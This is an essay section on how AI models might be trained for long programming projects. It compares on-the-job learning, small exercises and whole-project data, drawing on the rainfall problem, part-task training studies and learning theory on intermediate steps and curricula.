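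## The case for better learning methods instead of more task data

Both sides so far assume that AI models need a huge number of examples, and they disagree about what the examples should contain. A third view is that developers should instead improve how models learn. New employees learn much of a job by doing it, with far less practice than a model gets. A model that could do the same would not need millions of exercises or recordings of two-month projects.

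### Tasks that nobody can prepare for

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) illustrates this view with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel answers that the training would suit one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and the biologist would soon have another small judgement to make. Building a separate training program for each judgement would cost more than it saved. He argues that people are valuable to employers because they can learn such things from a few words of correction or from their own experience.

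According to Patel, everyone has to do a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge picked up on the job, and these change from person to person and from day to day. If we take the hundred literally, and training has prepared a model for 99% of these tasks, the chance of a day without an unfamiliar one is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming unfamiliar tasks turn up independently. Even at 99.9%, there would be an unfamiliar task about one day in ten. The model may manage it anyway, because an unfamiliar task often resembles a familiar one. Patel and his opponents disagree mainly about how often a model would handle such tasks.

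If Patel is right, a problem with training on subtasks is that it assumes the same actions recur in many projects. Finding a function and writing a test do recur, but a project can also depend on a fact that no set of exercises would include. For example, only the receptionist might know that a "K" next to an appointment in the salon's paper diary means the customer needs an allergy test before having their hair coloured.

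A thousand complete records of other booking sites wouldn't include it either. They might show programmers asking about odd marks in diaries. That is a useful habit to learn, but the answer is different at every salon. The data that AI companies buy from failed businesses has the same limitation, because a bankrupt airline's emails show how that airline worked.

Patel also sees a contradiction in what the AI labs are doing. They pay other companies to build RL environments, simulated settings where a model practises a skill such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, that makes "all this pre-baking pointless". If they won't, artificial general intelligence isn't close. Patel defines it as roughly the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the billions spent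 on experts' example answers to the era of expert systems, when developers paid specialists to help write their reasoning directly into programs.

A lab can expect models to learn much better in the 2030s and still want to sell one that can use Excel now. Patel thought it might take another 5 to 10 years for models to learn on the job as well as people do. He also accepts that it makes sense to train a model once on common tools, since every copy then has the skill. So his argument is strongest for work specific to one company or person, and much weaker for general programming skills.

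Patel also expects diminishing returns once AI agents can learn from their work and pool what they learn, which fits awkwardly with the argument for better learning methods. He thinks the first thousand consulting agents would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. But if consulting has so few important surprises, a large fixed collection of training tasks might cover most of them too. Patel can hold both positions only if most of the variety in the work comes from details that matter a lot at one company and hardly at all anywhere else.

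### Cheap exercises and many copies

Supporters of small exercises can reply that the macrophage example assumes a training program takes a lot of work to build. Developers can already generate millions of small coding tasks at low cost. If an AI system could produce suitable exercises for a single laboratory in an afternoon, building a training program might be worthwhile even for a task that lasts only a month.

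A reader who commented on Patel's essay went further, suggesting that a company's AI agents could notice a skill they lack, build environments for practising it, train in them and update every copy. The agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of them would be collecting it at once. With 20,000 copies, this would take a twentieth of the time a person needs.

This works only if many copies can gather the experience at once. The reader's own exception was winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. A more ordinary exception is the laboratory, where a new assistant might learn to recognise macrophages from 50 labelled dots. A system that needs 1,000 times as many would require 50,000. Labelling them would take the biologist about 140 hours at ten seconds a dot, and extra copies of the model wouldn't help, because she is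 the one who knows the answers.

The same reader suggested that in-context learning might be enough. A model learns in context when it uses information in its current input, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The biologist could show the model twenty dots, explain the difference, and have it save notes for the next day. Practice in enough different environments might make models good at this, just as training on enormous amounts of text gave them common sense. The exercises that Patel expects to become pointless would then have produced the learner he wants. This seems to me the best reply to his argument, though nobody knows how many environments it would take or whether notes can replace skill that people build over months.

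### Could AI invent a better learner?

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI might come to learn more efficiently. It distinguishes a lack of coverage, where the data doesn't show some skill at all, from a lack of quantity or quality. In one example, an AI company has plenty of finished financial models but no step-by-step records of experts building them, which is the same problem as with the booking site.

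Forethought expects that AI able to match people at AI research would speed up research inside data centres and lead to a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. An AI company could then automate a job using about as much experience of it as a human trainee gets, and the data could be as messy as what people learn from.

Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on simulated tasks could still work in real jobs, even though AI models often cope badly with unfamiliar work, because a trained network's limits aren't necessarily those of the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that mastered chess, also mastered Go when it trained on that game. Humans can learn string theory even though their ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network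 design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control.

The distinction is a good one, but AlphaZero is better evidence that a learning algorithm can be general than that it can learn from little data. It learned each game from scratch by playing tens of millions of games against itself, which was possible because a computer can simulate the rules perfectly and always determine who won. No such simulator exists for how a salon owner changes her mind. Forethought's argument requires an algorithm that works in many fields with little data, and human learning is the only example so far.

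Forethought sees four possible routes to better learning methods: better algorithms for training from scratch, better in-context learning, synthetic data based on a small amount of real experience, and a completely new approach. It is unsure about the first because it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to. It is more optimistic about in-context learning, although it expects models would have to store their "thoughts" in an internal form richer than words. Researchers could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then check whether it also speeds up learning in the game World of Warcraft or on a government's IT system. A method that passed such varied tests would probably work in an office too.

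Even this learner would need some records of real jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. To learn something only one person knows, such as what the "K" in the salon's diary means, the AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice. That would be slower, but a single apprenticeship might be enough.

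Patel had already considered whether automated researchers would solve the problem, and found it "super implausible". He argued that people have looked for such an algorithm for most of a century, and that these researchers would lack learning abilities that children have. I don't find that decisive, since engineers design aircraft without being able to fly themselves. The reader who commented on his essay pointed out that the AI wouldn't need special insight. If human researchers would take another 5 to 15 years, AI that did nearly all the coding and helped to analyse experiments might reduce that to one to three years.

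Weak learning methods would still slow the research down. Today's models understand the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it, but a technique that an AI invents next year will have no such literature. Forethought concludes that AIs doing research may be worse at using their own inventions than at using human ones, unless they first generate many examples. It thinks these data problems will delay the process but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes.

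A more serious difficulty is that developers may need to train AI on a large number of tasks before they can get an efficient learner. Forethought concedes that today's models need far more data than people do, and that what they learn from RL still seems to transfer only to a limited extent. If that continues, developers may have to create data for most parts of AI research before AI can do it, either by recording researchers' screens or by building many environments. They would then still have to choose between small exercises and whole projects, at least for AI research.

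### What short training already teaches

A milder claim is that today's methods already produce long-term understanding from short tasks. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is about as short as a task can be, yet they gain a good deal of knowledge about events that take months or years. For example, a current model can predict what will go wrong if a salon's booking system stores appointment times without a time zone and the salon then opens a branch abroad.

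A short piece of text can describe a long stretch of time. "We ignored time zones in March and spent the summer repairing bookings" covers half a year in a dozen words, and a model that predicts the second half of the sentence well has learned something about consequences. Texts also contain clues about the people who wrote them. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer properties of a text's author from the words alone, even though training gives it no direct evidence of what the author wanted or believed.

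A lot of long-term planning can also be done quickly. Listing the ways a design might fail takes an hour, even if the design has to last ten years. This favours training on subtasks, although forming a new concept or understanding an unfamiliar field may take weeks.

*The Scale Problem in AI* gives a reason for doubt. A model that learns from stretches of about 15 seconds may become good at predicting how objects collide, but it probably won't learn how people organise in politics over many years. The exception is settings where the model can observe everything relevant, because it can then apply what it knows about short periods repeatedly.

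Small errors grow quickly when a model does this. Suppose the salon's bookings rise by 1% a week and a model predicts 2%. Its forecast is only about 1% too high for next week but 67% too high for next year, since (1.02/1.01)⁵² ≈ 1.67. And if the most popular stylist is secretly planning to leave, repeating the forecast will not reveal it. Language models avoid some of this problem because their training texts include summaries of long periods, but people write such summaries much more often about wars and companies than about the daily decisions in a software project.

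A model may also understand a long plan but fail to carry it out. For example, it may advise programmers to write down every design decision, then fail to do so itself in the second week of a project. It has read the advice many times but has never had to repair a program without such notes. If the model already knows what good work looks like and only has to learn to act on it, a fairly small amount of training on whole tasks might fix this, and even a few hundred project records could help a lot.

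### How to tell whether the learner matters most

The clearest evidence for this view would be a model that gets much better at a particular job by doing it. Researchers could put a model to work at a company whose software and habits are not in its training data, give it the same documents and corrections as a new employee, and count its mistakes on day 1 and day 60. A second copy would do the same work but lose its notes and any updates every night. If the first copy learned about as fast as the employee and the second hardly improved, the model would have learned on the job in the way Patel has in mind.

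The researchers could then repeat the test with two more versions of the model, one given extra training on small exercises and the other on complete projects from elsewhere. Both would probably do better than the original model on day 1. If the original caught up within a few weeks, the extra data would matter little for long jobs. If one of the others stayed ahead for months, that would be evidence for the kind of training it had received.

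AI companies' purchases are weaker evidence. Patel thinks labs wouldn't train models to make PowerPoint slides if they expected the models to learn such things on the job. By the same reasoning, if a lab stopped buying training environments for these tasks while its models kept improving at office work, it might have found a better learning method. Or it might have found a way to generate the environments for almost nothing, which would support the case for training on small exercises.

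## How people learn to program, and what the comparison shows

The way people learn to program seems to be a good precedent for training models on small actions. Programmers learn what individual statements do, write short exercises, fix small faults in existing code, and only later build whole systems, all without studying thousands of complete products. Perhaps models can also progress from small tasks to large ones this way.

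The analogy contains two claims, that people need few whole projects and that they learn mainly from parts. Only the second claim supports training models on subtasks. People might need few projects because they learn a lot from each one, which would be a reason to build models that learn more from each project rather than to split up tasks.

Researchers have spent more than forty years watching beginners try to combine the parts of a program, and their work provides good evidence on whether people who know the parts can write a whole program.

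### The rainfall problem

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Elliot Soloway and his colleagues gave programming students a short task that teachers now call the rainfall problem. The student has to write a program that reads daily rainfall figures until it reaches 99999, which marks the end, and then prints their average. In the best-known version, the program must also ignore negative figures.

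If the figures are 4, 0, −2, 8 and 99999, the program should print 4, the average of 4, 0 and 8. It has to stop at the end marker, 99999, skip the negative figure, add up and count the others, and divide the sum by the count. It also has to check whether there are any valid figures, to avoid dividing by zero.

Each of these six parts takes a line or two, and most students have practised most of them by the end of a first course. The difficulty is fitting them together. If a student excludes negative figures when adding but not when counting, the total is still correct at 12, but the program divides it by four instead of three and prints 3 instead of 4. A student who makes this mistake may still understand checks, totals and counts.

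Soloway's group used the word "plan" for the standard way to achieve a small goal, and described several ways to combine plans. A programmer can put one plan after another, put one inside another, or merge them so that their lines mix. The usual solution to the rainfall problem merges four plans in a single loop. In 1986, James Spohrer and Soloway studied beginners' mistakes and concluded that many came from combining plans rather than from misunderstanding the programming language. Researchers have since found a similar gap in language models between handling the parts of a problem and handling the whole.

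At Yale in 1983, 14% of students in a first programming course solved the problem. The figure was 36% in the second course and 69% among third- and fourth-year students, according to Runestone Academy's *Teacher Note*. Students in a second course have written many loops, so ignorance of loops probably doesn't explain why nearly two thirds of them failed.

### Later results

Runestone Academy overstates the case when it adds that every study in the following 30 years came to the same result. In *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is?* (2015), Seppälä, Ihantola, Sorva and two co-authors surveyed the earlier studies and tested students at three Finnish universities. Success rates ranged from zero to almost three quarters. The lowest was in Simon's *Soloway's Rainfall Problem Has Become Harder* (2013), which used the problem as an exam question. The table gives some of the results,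 including those of Michael de Raadt, who tested two groups of students four years apart.

| Students | Number | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soloway's group, 1982, first course | 31 | 29% |
| Soloway's group, 1983, first course | 58 | 14% |
| Soloway's group, 1983, second course | 53 | 36% |
| De Raadt, 2003, no lessons on strategies | 42 | 2% |
| De Raadt, 2007, with lessons on strategies | 45 | 31% |
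| Simon, 2013 | 149 | 0% |
| Seppälä and colleagues, Aalto, 2013 | 151 | 45% |
| Seppälä and colleagues, Helsinki, 2014 | 192 | 53% |
| Seppälä and colleagues, Tampere, 2014 | 165 | 72% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. Several versions of the problem didn't require students to discard negative figures, and Simon's students had only about 20 minutes. Some other researchers counted unnecessary code as a mistake. The students at Aalto had an hour and no textbook, while those at Helsinki could work at home with the internet. At Tampere, students could submit their programs to an automatic checker as often as they liked, which probably helped them get the best results.

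About 1% of the Finnish students got the addition wrong, but between 24% and 44% mishandled the case with no valid figures. If we count solutions with one faulty or missing part as successes, the success rates rise to between 82% and 92%.

The formula for independent steps gives slightly lower success rates than these results, probably because the same students tended to make several of the mistakes. At Aalto, 56% of students handled the empty case correctly, 83% the negative figures and 91% the end marker, and nearly everyone managed the other three parts. Multiplying all six rates gives 40%, while 45% of the students got everything right. The same calculation gives 48% for Helsinki and 65% for Tampere, also a little below the real results.

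But these rates come from students writing the whole program. Nobody gave them the six parts as separate exercises, so we can't tell how much harder each part became when it had to fit with the others.

Some students may also have failed because they didn't know what their teachers wanted. The Finnish instructions didn't explicitly cover a list with only negative figures, and Seppälä and colleagues suspected that some students could have written the missing check if they had realised it was necessary. Even experts sometimes leave out checks that the instructions don't mention. Training on subtasks may not teach this skill, because a student who is asked to check for an empty list doesn't have to notice that the check is needed. The salon's owner won't mention that two customers might book the same slot at the same moment, so the programmer has to notice the problem.

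De Raadt's results are more encouraging. His second group had explicit lessons on standard strategies for solving such problems, and 14 of 45 students succeeded, compared with one of 42 in the first group. The groups were from different years, so other things may have changed too, but the improvement suggests that people can be taught directly to combine parts. This supports the premise that choosing how to break down a task is itself a learnable subtask.

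Solving the rainfall problem doesn't guarantee that a student can write larger programs either. Many of the working Finnish programs were put together so haphazardly that Seppälä and colleagues thought one more requirement would have caused a mistake, and a two-month project adds requirements almost every week.

### Practising parts or practising the whole

Psychologists have compared the two kinds of practice more directly, mostly outside programming. In part-task training, people practise the components of a task separately before doing all of it, while in whole-task training they practise the complete task from the start.

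Naylor and Briggs (1963), in *Effects of task complexity and task organization on the relative efficiency*, proposed that whether whole-task or part-task training works better depends on how complex the task is and on its organisation, meaning how strongly its components depend on one another. They predicted that whole-task training would be better when the components were closely connected, however complex the task, and that part-task training would become the better choice as complexity increased when the components were independent. They trained eight groups to predict sequences of events, varying complexity, organisation and training method, and the results supported their hypothesis.

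The salon's website has components of both kinds. Its photo gallery and price list have little to do with each other, so a programmer could learn to build them separately. But when a customer cancels an appointment, the booking system has to free the time slot, refund the deposit and stop the reminder message. Naylor and Briggs's principle implies that someone learning to build the booking system should practise on all of it. The principle is only a guide, though, because predicting events in a laboratory is very different from programming.

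In 2013 Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of many training experiments in a meta-analysis. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report that Wickens co-wrote, gives the meta-analysis's effect sizes, updated with later experiments by the same team. The report uses two measures. The transfer ratio is the whole-task performance of people who practised the parts divided by that of people who practised the whole. A ratio below 1 means practising the parts was worse. Hedges' g is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, and is negative if practising the parts was worse.

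Across 65 comparisons from 22 studies, the transfer ratio was 0.87, so people who had practised the parts did 13% worse. But the researchers could calculate Hedges' g for only 35 comparisons, and it was −0.06, which is close to zero and not statistically significant.

The timing of the parts mattered more. If people had to do the parts at the same time in the full task, the ratio fell to 0.71 and g to −0.35. The researchers think this is because someone who practises driving and looking for targets separately never practises dividing attention between them. If people did the parts one after another, part-task training neither helped nor hurt. The best results came from variable-priority training, in which people practise the whole task but concentrate on a different aspect each time. Its ratio was 1.27 and its g was +0.74.

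These figures look more precise than they are, because the researchers treated several comparisons from one study as independent. Results also conflict between individual experiments. In 1990 Ash and Holding split a keyboard exercise into three segments of eight notes, and people who practised the segments did better than those who practised the whole exercise. *Better Retention of Skill Operating a Simulated Hydraulic Excavator* (So, Proctor and colleagues, 2013) found that people who learned to dig a trench and load the soil remembered the skill better after part-task training.

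One of the Army team's experiments shows how hard it is to separate the method's effect from other causes. Trainees learned to drive a small robot vehicle by remote control while spotting other vehicles and identifying them as friendly, enemy or neutral. They practised in a simulator, then switched to a real robot a week later. Those who had practised only the parts in the simulator did as well as those who had practised only the whole task. A group that also practised the parts with the real equipment had fewer collisions and spent 46% less time on the robot in the final tests. Plott and colleagues credit both the method and the extra practice, but no group had extra practice at the whole task with the real robot, so the comparison can't show how much the method contributed.

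Programmers mostly do one thing at a time, so the neutral result for consecutive parts is the most relevant. It is fairly good news for training on subtasks, because if exercises in the parts work about as well as practice on the whole and cost far less, developers should use them. But consecutive steps aren't necessarily independent. A first-week decision to allow only one stylist per appointment affects nearly everything the programmer does later. The experiments also used tasks that take minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about decisions whose effects take months to appear.

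### Small complete programs

Besides isolated parts and full-sized projects, teachers can use projects that are complete but very small. The educational researcher Jeroen van Merriënboer and others developed one such method, the four-component instructional design model, in the early 1990s. Van Merriënboer, Clark and de Croock (2002) use it in *Blueprints for complex learning* to plan a course on searching for literature, a task much like the review that Stuhlmüller and Byun divided into separately supervised steps.

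The model's most important component is a series of whole tasks that start simple and become more complex. Students also get supportive information, which is the theory they need to make decisions, and procedural information, which is step-by-step help with routine actions when they need it. The last component is part-task practice, which supplements the whole tasks with repeated drills for selected skills that should become automatic.

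*Designing Instruction for Complex Learning* (Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2019) describes a course on building Android apps that follows this plan. The first assignment is a complete app with one screen. The app rolls a virtual die, and the user predicts whether the next number will be larger or smaller. By the end, students build apps with several screens that fetch recipes or film information from the internet. A traditional course would instead alternate lectures with exercises on single topics, such as loops or updating a database.

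Students get less help as they progress through each level of difficulty. The teacher first builds an app while thinking aloud, and the students build an identical one. They then finish apps that the teacher has partly written, and finally build some without help. Frerejean and colleagues argue that students who learn each part separately get little practice coordinating them.

The evidence for the course itself is weak. Students said the tasks helped them, but no one compared the course with a traditional one. Experiments on increasing difficulty partly support the general approach. Plott and colleagues report that increasing the difficulty in response to each trainee's performance had a 36% advantage over a fixed schedule, and that fixed schedules made later performance 23% worse. Starting with simple tasks may therefore be a good plan only if someone tracks when the student is ready for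 harder ones.

The Finnish students had also spent most of their practice time writing small complete programs, which casts doubt on the claim that programmers learn mainly from parts. Even to write a ten-line program, a student has to understand a request, choose an approach, combine several constructs and check the result. An exercise in which someone else has chosen the function and described the fault leaves out much of that work.

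Developers of AI models can use small complete programs too. A beginner can write a dice game in perhaps a few hours, so a developer could collect or generate thousands of examples. A model that builds one has to work from its own earlier code, but it doesn't get practice with requirements that emerge late in a project, such as when an owner mentions in week six that weddings need two stylists.

### How many long projects do people need?

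People who manage long projects well have usually completed several of similar length. A student who has only written three-paragraph essays often struggles with a first long paper, even if every paragraph is good. If people, who learn quickly, need experience with full-length projects, models probably need it too.

Most programmers would agree that they handled their third large project better than their first, and some of what they learned probably came from the length of the earlier projects. Experience and skill might also go together because companies give long projects to people who did well on earlier ones.

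The usual reply is that people needed only a few whole projects to learn. In *How I Think About Research Projects*, Panchekha estimates that a computer science project by one of his students should take about a year, from a vague idea to a published paper. At that rate, a student finishes about five during a five-year doctorate, which an AI developer would consider a very small dataset.

People also get to long projects gradually. Suppose a programmer goes from one-hour exercises to assignments that take a day (8 hours), a week (40), two months (320) and then a year (1,920). Each task is longer than anything the programmer has done before, but at most eight times as long as the previous one. On their first long project, programmers usually also have a supervisor who helps divide up the work and recognises dead ends early.

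People seem to need some whole projects to learn to program, but only a few. This supports training a model on a large amount of shorter work and then a small number of long projects, though it doesn't show how few long projects would be enough for a model.

### How models differ from student programmers

People appear to need far less data than models do. Someone who spends two hours a day reading at 250 words a minute reads about 220 million words in 20 years. A language model trained on ten trillion words has processed roughly 46,000 times as much text.

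Some researchers reply that people also take in an enormous amount of sensory data. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* rejects this explanation because most of that data is repetitive. Someone sitting at a computer for an hour sees nearly the same room the whole time. Deaf and blind people also often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) despite receiving much less sensory data.

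The same essay points out that networks look about as efficient as people or animals in some narrow comparisons. For example, researchers have raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a Transformer's, and language models can learn something of an unfamiliar language from a single book. We therefore can't tell from the enormous amount of text a model is trained on how many project records it would need afterwards. It might learn a lot from a few hundred or need hundreds of thousands. The human precedent would be much more useful if someone developed the learning algorithm Forethought hopes for, which would need no more examples than a person does.

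The comparison is harder still because the number of software projects a person has completed understates their relevant experience. A 25-year-old starting a first large software project has already spent years finishing school courses, keeping promises and dealing with the results of bad plans. Little of this involves code, but it teaches people to leave time for surprises and to ask when a request is unclear. A model has been trained on far more code and planning advice than any programmer has read, but it may have had very little practice in following a plan for months.

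Programmers also learn from their colleagues' comments. A reviewer who rejects the fix that locks the whole calendar can also suggest locking only one stylist's time slot, whereas a pass-or-fail mark at the end of the project gives at most one bit of information. Models can learn from written comments too, and automatic tests can supply some feedback cheaply, as they did for the students at Tampere. But someone still has to judge the design, and engineers who can do that are expensive.

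People also remember their work from one month to the next without deciding what to record. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* gives examples of knowledge that nobody stores in one place, such as product decisions from an in-person meeting and odd constraints that developers gradually pick up. A programmer who heard the receptionist explain the "K" in the salon's diary may recall it three weeks later while designing the booking form. A model without lasting memory can do this only if the fact is in its notes and it checks them. Student programmers already have this kind of memory, so programming courses spend little time on it, and a training programme for models that copied those courses would leave it out.

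Gradually lengthening the tasks and using complete tasks at every stage seem to be the parts of human education most worth copying. At Kim's rate of $1,000 for four hours, a million dollars would pay for recordings of 1,000 small programs that each take an afternoon, or of 12 projects like the booking site. Twelve such projects would give a junior programmer a lot of experience but may be far too few to train a model.

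## How much data smaller steps can save in theory

For some simple kinds of task, researchers can prove how much training a learner needs with and without help on the intermediate steps. This help can produce very large savings, though often in computation or failed attempts rather than in the number of examples needed.

### A puzzle with no partial credit

The standard example is parity, the question of whether a set of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd number of ones. Suppose somebody secretly chooses four positions in a string of eight bits, and a learner must work out from examples whether the bits in those positions contain an odd number of ones. If the secret positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, the string 11001011 has three ones in those positions (1, 0, 1 and 1), so the answer is odd.

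There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight. The right choice gives the correct answer every time, and each of the other 69 gives it for exactly half of the 256 possible strings, even if three of its four positions are right. For example, a learner that uses position 7 instead of 8 is right only when those two bits are equal, which is true of half the strings.

That makes parity very hard to learn by gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the average error, but with parity a nearly correct rule has the same error as a useless one, so almost no small change looks better than any other.

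Now suppose each example also includes three running results: whether positions 2 and 3 contain an odd number of ones, whether positions 5 and 8 do, and the combination of the two. For 11001011, these are odd, even and odd. Each result depends on two earlier values, and there are only 28 pairs of positions, so the learner can find the right pair for each result separately. The advantage grows quickly with length. A 32-bit string has about 601 million possible sets of 16 positions but only 496 pairs.

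About 40 random 32-bit strings with their answers are almost always enough to identify the right set, since each answer eliminates about half of the wrong ones. A computer can find the right set quickly by solving simultaneous equations. The running results help because gradient descent makes such poor use of the final answers.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that the gap is exponential for a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. With running results, the number of training updates the network needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of bits. Without them, the network does hardly better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of bits.

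They also trained Transformers on strings of 8 to 256 bits. Without running results, a Transformer learned nothing about the 32-bit puzzle in over two million training steps, but with them it learned the puzzle easily. The proof of failure covers only gradient descent that uses all the data for every update. Other researchers have shown that a version using small random samples can learn parity from a specially designed starting point.

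Wies and colleagues extended the positive result to any task that a computer can do in polynomial time. Such a task breaks down into simple logical operations, and each operation can be a subtask with its own label. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, some of these tasks are impossible to learn efficiently from the final answers alone.

In principle, this covers much practical work. But the subtasks are single logical operations, and nobody could write down and label the billions of them behind a booking site. Each subtask must also depend on only a few earlier results, because the amount of data needed to guarantee learning grows exponentially with their number. Reviewing the site's whole design, for example, depends on dozens of earlier decisions.

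During training, the network receives the correct earlier results, but afterwards it has to rely on its own. Wies and colleagues show that the error rate of its final answers is then at most the sum of its error rates on the steps. With 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% on each, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. Unlike pⁿ, this limit holds even if the errors aren't independent. But the 0.1% has to be the error rate on steps inside complete problems, so the theorem supports labelling the steps of whole tasks more directly than it supports training on isolated pieces.

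*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a one-layer Transformer can learn parity through two-bit subtasks without being given the correct earlier results during training. The model can use its own previous outputs instead, provided that something keeps its chain of reasoning consistent.

### Seeing the work as well as the answer

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) examines how the number of examples a learner needs depends on the length of the work. The learner has to imitate an unknown rule that produces one token at a time from the text so far, and the T-th token is the answer. The learner sees either just questions and answers or all the tokens in between as well.

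The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the possible rules are. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of yes-or-no cases that the rules could label in every possible way. If the examples show only final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to the VC dimension times the number of steps, T. For some sets of rules with a VC dimension of 10, applied over 1,000 steps, a learner with fewer than 5,000 examples will probably still get at least a quarter of new questions wrong.

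If the learner sees the steps, the number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of T, according to Joshi and colleagues. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that it need not grow with T at all. They also found that if the learner sees only the answers, the number can grow at almost any rate from zero to proportional to T, depending on the rules. Longer tasks therefore don't always require more examples, even when the learner can't see the steps.

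For some sets of rules, the steps save no examples. If the set is finite, a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of its size is enough with or without the steps, much as 40 examples are enough for the 32-bit puzzle. The biggest gain is again in computation. One of Joshi and colleagues' examples is a rule that adds up weighted recent bits and checks whether the total passes a threshold. A learner that sees every step can find such a rule with linear programming, a routine calculation. If common cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can learn these rules from answers alone.

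These savings require every step to follow the same rule. If each step could follow a different rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T, even with all the work visible. This requirement is a mathematical version of the premise that the same actions recur. Programming comes fairly close to meeting it when the work repeats one cycle of reading, editing and testing a thousand times, but not when it calls for a new skill every week.

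The theorems also cover only the number of examples needed, not the cost of collecting them. Because finished websites are almost free to collect, a full record of a project saves money only if it replaces a huge number of them.

But a learner may not need to see every step. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a state, as when someone keeps a running total. The learner can ask for the correct state at any point, and each answer counts toward the data it uses. The paper's algorithm learns short stretches, joins them into longer ones, and chooses which states to ask about. Labelling every state in a single task of T steps would take T answers, but the number the algorithm needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

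This is closer to training on pieces, because any stretch of the task is a smaller task of the same kind. It works because the state contains everything from the past that still matters, whereas an exercise taken from the middle of the booking site may leave some of that out.

### Checking the parts of a system

Splitting a system into smaller parts can also reduce the data needed to test it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, made this argument for self-driving cars at the company Mobileye. If a system fails once in a million cases, testers need about a million cases to expect one failure. Training probably takes many more.

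Suppose instead that an accident requires three failures at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the failures are almost independent, the chance of all three is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testing the whole system for such a low rate would take around 10¹⁸ cases. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, about 16 million cases with none of the three failures would establish that rate with 95% confidence.

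The failure probabilities multiply because the parts are backups, such as a camera and a radar that both look for vehicles. Most parts of a website aren't backups for each other, since a working payment page doesn't help if the calendar is broken. Their failure probabilities add up instead. Software does have some backups, though. A double booking reaches customers only if both the tests and the reviewer miss the mistake.

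Independence is also hard to verify. If the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million and their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a trillion cases. If the radar instead misses 1% of the vehicles that the camera misses, perhaps because of their unusual shape, both fail once in 100 million cases. Measuring that 1% would require many camera failures, and each takes about a million cases to find. Engineers therefore have to rely on what they know about cameras and radars.

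The formula has a separate term for failures that happen when every part works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes, and assume that such events are very rare. In software, such failures may be common, since a website can pass all its tests and still be unusable.

### Why late rewards slow down learning

Reinforcement learning based on the final result works only if some of the model's attempts succeed. By the formula pⁿ, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task with probability 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115, or about once in 87 attempts. With 40 steps it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts, and with 100 steps about once in 4.9 billion.

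Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, worked out what this does to training when the only reward comes at the end. An update to the model is useful if its signal is large compared with the random noise from having only a limited number of attempts. For long tasks that the model rarely completes, they show that

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ N × s

where N is the number of attempts behind the update and s is the chance of full success. As s falls exponentially with the number of steps, N has to rise exponentially to compensate. Even a noise-free update would achieve less, because the improvement it brings shrinks roughly with s².

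A curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, avoids this. The model practises one-step tasks until it is reliable, then two-step tasks, and so on. To complete 20-step tasks half the time, it must get each step right about 96.6% of the time, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5. If it has reached that rate on the first 19 steps when it starts on the 20-step tasks, it already gets through those steps in about 52% of attempts. If it gets the last step right 80% of the time, it completes about 41% of the tasks, compared with one in 87 without the curriculum.

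With this approach, the number of attempts per update grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The total amount of training is polynomial in the number of steps, as long as steps don't become too hard to improve as they approach the target. Motwani and colleagues find that the curriculum scales as well as a method that rewards every correct step, but doesn't require anyone to grade the steps. Training on a random mixture of lengths would take about 20 times as long for a 20-step task, because only about one update in 20 would use the length the model is ready to learn from.

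The proof makes the strong simplifying assumption that a step's chance of success is the product of a basic skill shared by all steps and a separate skill for working at that depth in the task. Each depth has its own parameters, or weights, so practice on shorter tasks can't improve the skills needed at later depths. If the basic skill were perfect and each of the 19 steps after the first had a depth skill of 0.9, practice on single steps could never raise success on the whole task above 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

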